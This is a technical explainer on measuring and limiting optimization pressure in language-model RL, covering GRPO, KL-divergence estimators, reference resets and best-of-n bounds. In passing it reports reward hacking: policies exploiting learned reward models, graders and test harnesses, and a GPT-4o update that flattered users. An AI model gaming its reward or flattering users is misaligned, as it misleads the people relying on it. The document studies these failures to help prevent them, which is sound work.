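# Measuring and limiting optimization pressure in language model training

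## What optimization pressure is and why trainers limit it

Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favors high-scoring outputs over what a language model would otherwise have produced. Developers apply it deliberately. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and supervised training on sample answers teaches it to respond to requests. Reinforcement learning (RL) then makes responses that earn a high score, or reward, more likely. The score only approximates what developers want. Early in training, the approximation is usually good enough that answers improve, but later the model can drift toward responses that score well but aren't what developers want. Developers limit the pressure to keep the improvement and avoid the drift, though a model that stays close to its starting point may also learn less.

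### One RL step

In RL, the language model is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Trainers measure how far it drifts from a *reference policy*, a fixed model that is usually the checkpoint from the start of RL.

In one RL step, the trainer samples responses from the policy, scores them, and updates the model's weights to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a common way to size the update, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each response, GRPO computes an advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the group sampled for the same prompt from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses to one question score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.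 The update makes the last response more probable and the first less probable, and does not push the middle two either way. Because the same weights produce every response, text that resembles the highest-scoring response also becomes more probable, on this prompt and on others. If that response was also the longest of the four, the model's answers in general may become slightly longer after the step.

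The numbers in a real run are larger. DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. It counted every weight update as a step, and each round of sampling produced enough responses for 16 updates, so step counts from different papers may not represent the same amount of training.

Rewards come from two kinds of source. A *learned reward model* is a neural network that trainers fit to human comparisons. Annotators choose between two responses, and the network learns scores that predict their choices. In the usual formula, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. Training against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *verifiable reward* comes from a checker, which compares a final answer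 with the known solution or runs code against tests. DeepSeek-AI chose checkers for mathematics and code because, in its experience, large-scale RL tends to exploit flaws in learned reward models, which is called reward hacking.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximizes. The *gold reward* is a stand-in for what the developers want; they use it to judge the result and never optimize it directly. Careful human evaluation could serve as the gold reward, but it is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They labeled pairs of responses with that model, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and trained the policy only against the smaller ones. Both scores were easy to compute, so Gao and colleagues could track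 them throughout training, and they saw the gold reward rise and then fall.

*Overoptimization* occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward on fresh prompts too. Checking the proxy score on held-out prompts therefore does not detect overoptimization.

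OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made the model endorse almost anything a user said. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the other rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in a trial preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked flattery.

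A verifiable reward, such as passing a test suite, is also a proxy for what trainers want, though often a much more accurate one. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, and Lambert includes models that exploit graders and test harnesses among current examples of this gap between the reward and what trainers want.

### The long-answer example

Suppose annotators tend to prefer longer answers because these tend to contain more of what they need. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that annotators may associate length with quality without noticing it. Under mild pressure, the policy stops giving one-line replies to questions that deserve a paragraph, which helps readers. If the pressure is strong, answers keep growing after the useful content has run out. The proxy reward still rises, but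 the gold reward stalls and then drops once readers have to dig for the answer.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gain in real training came from longer answers, using 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. In its three preference datasets, the longer answer won only 56% to 63% of the time, yet the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, up to 0.72 on WebGPT, a long-form question-answering dataset. The reward models found most comparisons hard to learn, and the minority they learned confidently were largely those where length predicted the winner. RL on WebGPT then raised the average answer from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. To separate out the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the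 gain remained. This was the study's most extreme result, and few answers from before and after training shared a bin. On the other two datasets, 27% and 53% of the gain remained.

Another experiment by Singhal and colleagues comes closer to showing the point at which lengthening answers stops helping. They dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, with the highest score at a set target. On a dataset of multi-turn conversations, training with a penalty on distance from the starting model lengthened answers from 59 to 98 tokens, and the new answers won 64% of comparisons against the old. Without the penalty, answers reached 163 tokens and won 51%, about the rate expected by chance. WebGPT showed a similar but weaker pattern (56% with the penalty, 53% without), while technical questions from Stack Exchange showed almost no difference. The judges were language models standing in for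 humans and may favor length themselves, which if anything strengthens the evidence that the longest answers were no better. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty did more than limit length, since repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model and is therefore penalized heavily.

Responses can get longer during training without getting worse. R1-Zero's responses also grew throughout training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended on correct answers and proper format, not on length, and the longer responses contained more working.

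Developers also try to repair the reward model instead of limiting the pressure. Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in their preference data. On WebGPT, this removed the reward model's correlation with length but left it barely better than chance at predicting preferences. On the conversation data, the correlation hardly changed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise or a padded correct one. An older model favored padding, but several recent ones penalized padding so heavily that concise wrong answers could outscore padded correct ones.

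Fixing one flaw can cause others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward during GRPO training. Answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Neither change appeared without the length penalty. The experiment covers one small model, and its training already included a mild penalty on distance from the starting model, so it gives no assurance that such limits prevent every substitution. Still, it gives trainers a reason to monitor the total optimization pressure as well as the flaw they know about.

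Goodhart's law underlies all these cases. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, two of which recur in work on RL.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for positive noise. If the goal and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the expected goal rises only half a point for each point of proxy reward, but it keeps rising, so this effect gives no reason to stop optimizing.

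*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes outputs into a range where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, such as answers far longer than any the annotators compared. More pressure can then make the outputs worse. Gao and colleagues expect this form to explain most of the fall in gold reward they measured.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents, connects the extremal form of Goodhart's law with limits on optimization pressure. The problem does not arise in typical outputs, but optimizing too hard produces outputs outside the typical range. This is the basic reason to keep a policy near its reference.

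### Three kinds of pressure, and effort

Researchers use "pressure" for three different quantities, and a training run can be high on one and low on another.

One measure of optimization pressure is how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The standard metric is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, trainers sample responses from the trained policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios.

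Optimization pressure also depends on how selectively the developer picks outputs. In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. The usual measure of pressure for this method is the logarithm of n.

KL divergence and the log n measure of best-of-n sampling both use logarithms, and the base sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits and the natural logarithm gives nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Learning how a fair coin fell gives 1 bit of information, or 0.69 nats. Learning how a fair six-sided die fell gives log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, or ln 6 = 1.79 nats. If a reference policy gives six different answers equally often, and training produces a policy that always gives the same one of them, that answer's probability rises from 1/6 to 1 and the KL divergence is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. Keeping the best of six samples also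 comes to 1.79 nats on the log n measure, although it generally shifts the distribution of outputs by less than that.

The third quantity is reward gain, the rise in average reward over the reference policy. Each reward model has its own scale, so a gain of 0.8 under one may not be comparable to a gain of 0.8 under another. Proxy reward can also rise without any rise in gold reward.

A policy can easily move away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, without earning more reward. For example, suppose a policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Of course", and the reward ignores opening words. If training happens to settle on "Sure", the policy has moved 0.69 nats with no gain in reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

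Effort is different from optimization pressure, because a run can use many steps, many samples and a lot of compute while the policy hardly moves. Under the GRPO formula, if all 16 responses to a question are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, and the reward from that question doesn't push the policy in any direction. A run could therefore spend thousands of steps on problems that are too easy or too hard and end up about where it began. A strong KL penalty has a similar effect. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the distance from the starting policy leveled off under such penalties while training continued. In best-of-n selection, increasing the number of samples sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, adds only 4.1 nats of selectivity.

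The common limits each act on a different one of these quantities. A KL penalty acts on distance by subtracting from the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy. Lambert describes it as the main control in practice. The penalty only limits distance from the current reference, so when DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, the total drift could keep growing. Early stopping acts on an observed score. Trainers evaluate checkpoints during training and keep the one from before the score declined. That score can't be the proxy reward, which is still rising in an overoptimized run. A cap on RL steps acts on effort. In the second RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The cap doesn't control the learning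 rate or how often sampled responses differ in score, and both affect how far the policy moves in those 400 steps.

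## KL divergence from the reference policy as a measure

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outputs. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of response y under the trained policy, and q(y) its probability under the reference policy. The divergence from the trained policy to the reference is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible response. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Lambert, in *Q&A 2*, explains it as an extra coding cost: how much more it takes, on average, to encode the trained policy's responses with a code designed for the reference policy.

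The smallest case has one token and two options. Suppose the reference policy answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the trained policy answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats

or 0.029 bits. The "no" term is negative because the trained policy gives that answer less often than the reference does. Single terms can be negative, but the whole sum can't.

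### From tokens to responses

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the divergence for whole responses as the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Each term compares the two policies' next-token distributions after the same preceding text, which comes from the trained policy. The end-of-response marker counts as a token, so a change in typical length also contributes to the sum.

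A divergence of 0.002 nats per token is tiny, equivalent in the yes-or-no case to a shift from 50% to about 53%. Over a 10,000-token response, though, it adds up to 20 nats, so a typical response is about 485 million (e²⁰) times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference. At the same rate, a 100-token answer comes to 0.2 nats. A reported KL of 20 could therefore come from a reasoning model that has hardly changed at any single token, or from a chatbot whose short answers have changed a great deal.

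Published KL figures follow different conventions, so the same responses can yield several correct values. Sample code in Lambert's *Lecture 10* sums the log-ratios over a response, while the GRPO objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) averages the KL term over the response's tokens. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total of 1 nat, and another has 10,000 tokens and a total of 20 nats. The mean per response is 10.5 nats. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.006 nats per token, but pooling all 10,100 tokens gives 0.002.

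The measured KL also depends on the choice of prompts. Researchers report an average over a set of prompts, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. If a policy has moved 20 nats on mathematics and 0.5 nats on everything else, its KL is 20 nats on a mathematics test set and 2.45 nats on a mixture in which one prompt in ten is mathematical.

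The sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, changes the KL divergence. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference policy gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.5 each, this temperature leaves them unchanged. If the trained policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, they become 0.69 and 0.31. The divergence rises from 0.020 to 0.076 nats, although the model's weights haven't changed. Some trainers also exclude the least probable tokens when they sample. The average log-ratio computed from the full probabilities then no longer estimates the divergence of the policy that generated the text.

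The KL value also depends on which checkpoint is the reference. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows a run that applied RL directly to a pretrained model, OLMo-2-7B, so its KL measures all drift since pretraining. Most RLHF runs start from a model that has already had supervised training, so their KL excludes that earlier change. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also uses the KL between the policy that generated a batch of responses and the policy being updated on them. This KL measures drift over a few updates, so it can stay small throughout a run that ends far from its starting model. According to Lambert, several 2026 recipes for training models to use tools control this short-range drift and drop the penalty on distance from the starting model.

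### The two directions

Swapping the two policies gives a different quantity, KL(q‖p), which averages over the reference policy's responses. In the yes-or-no case, both directions come to 0.020 nats because the policies are close. The two values differ more as the policies move apart. The table shows two changes in how often a policy uses each of two phrasings.

| Change during training | Reference | Trained | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
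|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost drops a common phrasing | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Takes up a rare phrasing | 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

KL(p‖q) mainly penalizes new behavior. It would reach only 0.69 nats if the trained policy dropped the common phrasing completely, but it would be infinite if the reference had never used the rare phrasing. KL(q‖p) mainly penalizes lost behavior, and it would be infinite in the first case.

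RL pipelines use KL(p‖q), where p is the trained policy and q is the starting model. This direction is convenient because it averages over the trained policy's responses, which RL generates anyway. It also heavily penalizes the outputs that trainers worry about most, those that score well but that the starting model would almost never have written. However, it penalizes lost variety only lightly.

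Most papers call KL(p‖q) the "reverse" KL, but Tang and Munos use that name for KL(q‖p), so readers need to check the formula. Many textbooks describe KL(p‖q) as "mode-seeking", meaning that minimizing it concentrates a policy on a few favored outputs. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper by GX-Chen and colleagues that qualifies this for language models. According to that paper, how varied the outputs remain depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

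KL(q‖p) is still useful as a measurement. Lambert reports a study by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) in which KL(q‖p), measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much of its earlier ability a model lost (R² = 0.96).

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Trainers can't sum over every response, because a language model can produce infinitely many, so they estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging a function of the ratio r = q(y)/p(y). *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three such functions, k1, k2 and k3. The table applies them to the yes-or-no case, where the exact divergence is 0.0201 nats.

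| Estimator | Formula | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 |
| k2 | ½(ln r)² | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0199 |
| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | 0.0157 | 0.0269 | 0.0201 |

The k1 estimator comes from the definition of KL divergence. It is unbiased, so its average over many samples equals the divergence, but its individual values are about ten times as large as the divergence. The k2 estimator is never negative and varies much less, but it is biased. The k3 estimator adds r − 1 to k1. Over samples from the trained policy, r averages exactly 1, so adding r − 1 doesn't change the average. The r − 1 term also tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. Because ln r never exceeds r − 1, k3 can't be negative.

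Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Estimating the divergence to within about 10% would therefore take roughly 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2's bias had grown from 0.2% to 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2.

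Amini and colleagues point out that k3 isn't guaranteed to have lower variance than k1, and in their experiments its variance could be unbounded. k3 becomes very large on responses that are much less likely under the trained policy than under the reference. For a response with probability 0.1 under the reference and 0.0001 under the trained policy, k1 is −6.9 but k3 is 992. A batch of 1,000 responses will usually miss it and give a k3 average about 0.1 nats too low, while a batch that contains it once will give an average about 0.9 nats too high. The problem is worse when trainers compute a single r for a whole response, because log-ratios of tens of nats are then common. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for this reason.

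Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that removes part of the noise. It still samples the text, but computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary at each position. In the yes-or-no case, it gives 0.0201 whichever answer comes up. Its average is correct, and its variance is never higher than k1's. On GPT-2 models trained to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable readings of the methods they compared. But storing a distribution over the full vocabulary at every token takes memory, so many implementations record only the probability of the sampled token.

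According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), the AlpacaFarm code for RLHF replaces negative k1 values with zero, which reduces variance but biases the estimate. In the yes-or-no case, this would raise the average from 0.020 to 0.109 nats, more than five times the true value. The k3 estimate is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the trained policy, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. On other text, it still gives a plausible non-negative number but estimates neither direction of the divergence.

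### How a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

To keep a policy near its reference, trainers also need the gradient of the divergence, which shows how to change the weights to reduce it. Early RLHF systems subtracted the KL estimate from the reward as a plain number, while GRPO adds it to the loss, which training software differentiates automatically. Both methods scale the estimate by a coefficient, β.

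A change in the weights affects an estimator's average by changing both the estimator's value on each response and how often the policy produces that response. Differentiating the loss on a batch of existing samples captures only the change in value.

For k1, this omission removes the whole effect. In the yes-or-no case, when the probability of "yes" increases slightly, the k1 value for "yes" rises at a rate of 1/0.6 = 1.67 and the value for "no" falls at 1/0.4 = 2.5. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the two rates cancel, since 0.6 × 1.67 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0. Tang and Munos show that the rates always cancel in this way because probabilities sum to one. A trainer who puts k1 in the loss therefore gets an accurate KL reading, but the term does not, on average, pull the policy toward the reference.

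The next table gives the average slope that each estimator produces in the loss, first with "yes" at 0.6 and then at 0.99.

| Placed in the loss | Slope at 0.6 | Slope at 0.99 | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL(p‖q) | 0.405 | 4.6 | KL(p‖q) |
| k1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| k2 | 0.405 | 4.6 | KL(p‖q) |
| k3 | 0.417 | 49.5 | KL(q‖p) |

The k2 estimator has the right gradient, although its value is biased. The k3 estimator gives the right value, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the policy and the reference swapped. This error hardly matters while the two are close. When the policy answers "yes" with probability 0.99, however, k3's gradient is nearly eleven times too large, and the excess comes from the 1% of samples in which the policy still answers "no". *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the same problem in large-scale training, where tokens that have become much less probable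 under the policy than under the reference receive disproportionately large weights, and the resulting noisy updates destabilize training.

The two directions penalize different changes, so they lead to different final policies. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy for each. With KL(p‖q), it is proportional to q(y)·exp(reward/β). With KL(q‖p), it is βq(y)/(λ − reward), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference gives two responses equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1, the final probability of the better response is 73% under KL(p‖q) and 71% under KL(q‖p). At β = 0.2, the probabilities are 99% and 91%, respectively.

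The standard remedy is to put k1 in the reward. The RL update then accounts for how often the policy produces each response. It omits the gradient of k1 itself, but that term averages zero, so the gradient is complete. The update also accounts for the effect of early tokens on later divergence. An early token changes which text follows, and the two policies may differ more on some continuations than on others. Tang and Munos show that a loss summed over tokens omits this effect even when each token's own gradient is correct.

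Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at several values of β. With k3 in the reward, it collapsed partly or completely at every value they tried. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

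Tang and Munos found less difference in a similar setting. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, using the correct gradient and putting k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at any given KL. They saw a clear gap only when they trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two policies start far apart. In that case, putting k3 in the loss reduced KL(p‖q) only slightly.

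The two studies may not conflict, since Tang and Munos compared training reward at equal KL, while Shah and colleagues compared test accuracy at equal β. The same β can constrain a policy more or less strongly depending on the estimator, which makes β a poor substitute for the measured divergence in training reports. This difference in strength may account for part of the advantage that Shah and colleagues measured. But they also tracked KL(q‖p) and the variety of the policy's outputs, and neither explained the gap.

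*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by the token's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. This ratio corrects both for samples from a slightly outdated policy and for the error in the gradient. Right after sampling, the ratio equals 1 and doesn't change the value of k3, but it depends on the weights, so differentiating it adds the missing term for how the token's frequency changes. In the yes-or-no case at 0.6, the average slope moves from 0.417 to the correct 0.405. This corrects the gradient only for single tokens. Shah and colleagues explain that also correcting for a token's influence on later text would require a ratio for the whole sequence, which becomes very noisy for long responses.

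### Changes of style

Changes that don't affect the reward, such as choosing "Sure" over "Of course", can account for most of the KL of a long response. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains 200 places where two wordings are equally good, and the reference chooses each wording half the time. If training makes the policy choose one of them 90% of the time, each place adds 0.37 nats, for a total of 74, with no effect on the reward. Now suppose training leaves the wording unchanged but reduces the policy's accuracy on the final answer from 90% to 10%. If the answer is a single token with one common wrong alternative, this adds 1.8 nats.

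How much a style adds to the divergence also depends on how predictable it is under the reference. Suppose the reference writes one response in 100 with British spelling throughout, and training makes the policy always write that way while changing nothing else. The divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, however long the responses are. Once a response contains "colour", the reference gives "favour" a high probability, so later spellings add little. The 200 wordings add much more because each choice is independent of the others under the reference.

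In the OLMo run that Lambert shows, which had no KL penalty, the reward climbed over about a million sampled responses while the KL rose and then fluctuated, so similar KL values went with different rewards. Lambert describes this pattern as healthy and treats a very large KL mainly as a sign of a bug or a broken model. Because KL is summed over tokens, trainers can see which tokens account for a high value. If most of it comes from openings, formatting and synonyms, the policy has drifted in style, and a tighter KL limit would partly restrict changes that nobody needs to prevent.

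### Resetting the reference

When trainers replace the reference with the current policy during a run, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1-Zero, the KL drops to zero because the two policies are then identical, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. For example, if training raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 in four stages, with a reset after each, the KL is zero after the last reset despite the total change.

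| Probability of "yes" at the end of the stage | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.368 |

The reading never exceeds 0.037 nats, while the actual drift reaches ten times that. Even the sum of the four readings is only 0.104 nats. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergences of successive steps can add up to less than the divergence between the first and last policies. The sum can also overstate the drift. A policy that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and back, with the reference reset in between, accumulates 0.041 nats even though it ends where it began.

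DeepSeek-AI's resets divided R1-Zero's training into 26 such stages, and the KL in the penalty never covered more than the current one.

Starting a new training stage can have the same effect as an explicit reset. DeepSeek-AI trained specialist models with large-scale RL, used them to generate training data for DeepSeek-V3.2, and then applied RL to that model. KL divergence measured from the start of this final RL stage would leave out everything the model learned from the specialists, including any habits they had picked up by exploiting their rewards.

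Trainers who reset the reference policy to improve capability can still measure the full drift from the original model. They need to keep the original checkpoint, sample responses from the current policy at intervals, and compute the responses' log-probabilities under both models. Each measurement takes one extra pass of the original model over a few hundred responses and doesn't affect training.

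## Best-of-n selection and the log n measure

Best-of-n selection does not change the model's weights, so there is no training run in which to track drift. It still produces a new policy, because users see some responses more often than the reference policy would write them. The size of this shift depends only on n and how the responses rank by reward, so a developer can calculate it instead of measuring it.

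### The distribution of winners

Rank all the responses that the reference policy might give to a prompt by reward, and let u be a response's quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If no two responses tie, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is the density of winners at quantile u. The reference's own density is 1 everywhere, so

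probability under best-of-n ÷ probability under the reference = n·uⁿ⁻¹

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the original model as nu^(n−1), where u is the response's reward quantile. With n = 16, the best response becomes 16 times as probable, a response at u = 0.9 becomes 3.3 times as probable, and the median response becomes about 2,000 times less probable. The ratio is 1 at u = 0.83, so best-of-16 makes the top 17% of responses more probable and the rest less probable.

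The reward's numerical values don't appear in the ratio, so doubling every score leaves best-of-n unchanged. Under a KL penalty with a fixed β, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that best-of-n gives the policy that KL-penalized RL would reach if the reward were ln u and β were 1/(n − 1). Because ln u drops steeply near zero and is almost flat near one, this reward does more to discourage bad responses than to separate good ones from the best.

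### The largest ratio and the average

People often confuse two measures of this shift. The first is the largest possible ratio, which is n at u = 1, or ln n nats (log₂ n bits) on a log scale.

The second is the average log ratio over the winners, which is the KL divergence from the reference. At quantile u, the log ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For a single draw, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best of n draws has the smallest of n such values, and its mean is 1/n. The average log ratio is therefore

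KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Largest log ratio, log₂ n (bits) | Average log ratio, KL formula (nats) | Average log ratio, KL formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 6.00 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

For large n, the two numbers differ by almost exactly 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. "4 bits" and "1.84 nats" can both correctly describe best-of-16 because they measure different quantities in different units.

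Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives formulas for several other divergences. One is the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order, and higher orders give large probability ratios more weight. For n = 16, it equals the KL value of 1.84 nats at order 1 and 2.11 nats at order 2, and it approaches ln 16 = 2.77 nats as the order grows. Mroueh also covers the KL with the two policies swapped, which mainly reflects how much of the original policy's behavior has been lost. This KL equals n − 1 − ln n, or 12.2 nats for n = 16. It is large because best-of-16 almost never returns anything from the lower half of the ranking.

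The ceiling of n on the ratio can also be proved more simply, without ranks. The winner is one of the n draws, and each draw is a given response y with probability q(y), so best-of-n returns y with probability at most n·q(y). The same argument covers any category of responses and any rule for picking the winner. If the reference exploits a bug in a grader once in a million responses, best-of-16 returns such exploits at most 16 times in a million, however highly the grader scores them. A limit on an average, such as a KL budget, gives weaker protection because a few rare outputs can become much more likely while the average stays within the limit.

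### When the KL formula is too high

For several years researchers, including Gao and colleagues in their overoptimization experiments, treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound.

Their simplest counterexample has two outcomes, each with probability 0.5 under the reference, one of which earns more reward. Best-of-n returns the worse outcome only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The better outcome's probability can at most double, from 0.5 to 1, so the KL can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

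| n | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) | Estimator of Beirami and colleagues (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The formula fails here because the draws repeat. Once the better outcome has come up, further draws can't improve on it. The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it works well when n²δ is much less than 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats at n = 16 requires that no response have a probability above about 1 in 48,000. Long answers usually meet this condition easily, which is why Gui and colleagues treat the formula as practically exact. Short factual answers don't meet it, and for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the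 formula was already loose at n ≈ 20 with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator for cases like these, where the formula overstates the KL divergence and an exact calculation would require the probabilities of all possible responses. It needs only n and the selected response's probability under the reference model. The estimate is close to the formula when that probability is so low that n draws would hardly ever repeat the response, and close to the negative logarithm of the probability when n draws would almost certainly repeat it. The estimate never exceeds the formula, and they conjecture that on average it doesn't fall below the true KL divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests produced no counterexample. The estimate can be noisy when the selected response's probability varies a lot from one batch of draws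 to the next.

Tied rewards cause a similar error, even if no text repeats. Beirami and colleagues assume that every response has a different reward, which isn't true when a checker only returns pass or fail. Mroueh proves the upper bound without this assumption. His proof starts from continuous scores without ties, for which the formula is exact, and converts them into the actual rewards. Merging different scores into ties can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, so the KL can fall but not rise. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and the developer uses a pass-or-fail checker and breaks ties at random. The true KL is then the same as in the two-outcome example, 0.69 nats for n = 16, even if every solution is worded differently. If the policy solves the problem only 1% of the time, best-of-16 raises this to 15%, and the KL is 0.27 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats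 in both cases. The estimator misses this too, because it depends on the probability of the text and not on how many other responses earned the same reward.

More recent theory, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), uses the formula as an upper bound on KL. Older graphs that plot reward against the formula's KL are still usable, but they overstate the KL of best-of-n, so the method may reach the same reward with less drift than they show.

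### Win rate

If no scores tie, best-of-n beats a single reference response with probability n/(n + 1). The n candidates and the opponent are all drawn from the reference, so each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-16 therefore wins 94% of the time. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound, because ties lower the win rate. In the two-outcome example, the win rate never exceeds 75%, counting a tie as half a win.

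These wins are measured by the same reward used to select the responses. If that reward is a proxy, the gold reward can fall at large n even as the win rate approaches 100%, so developers tune n.

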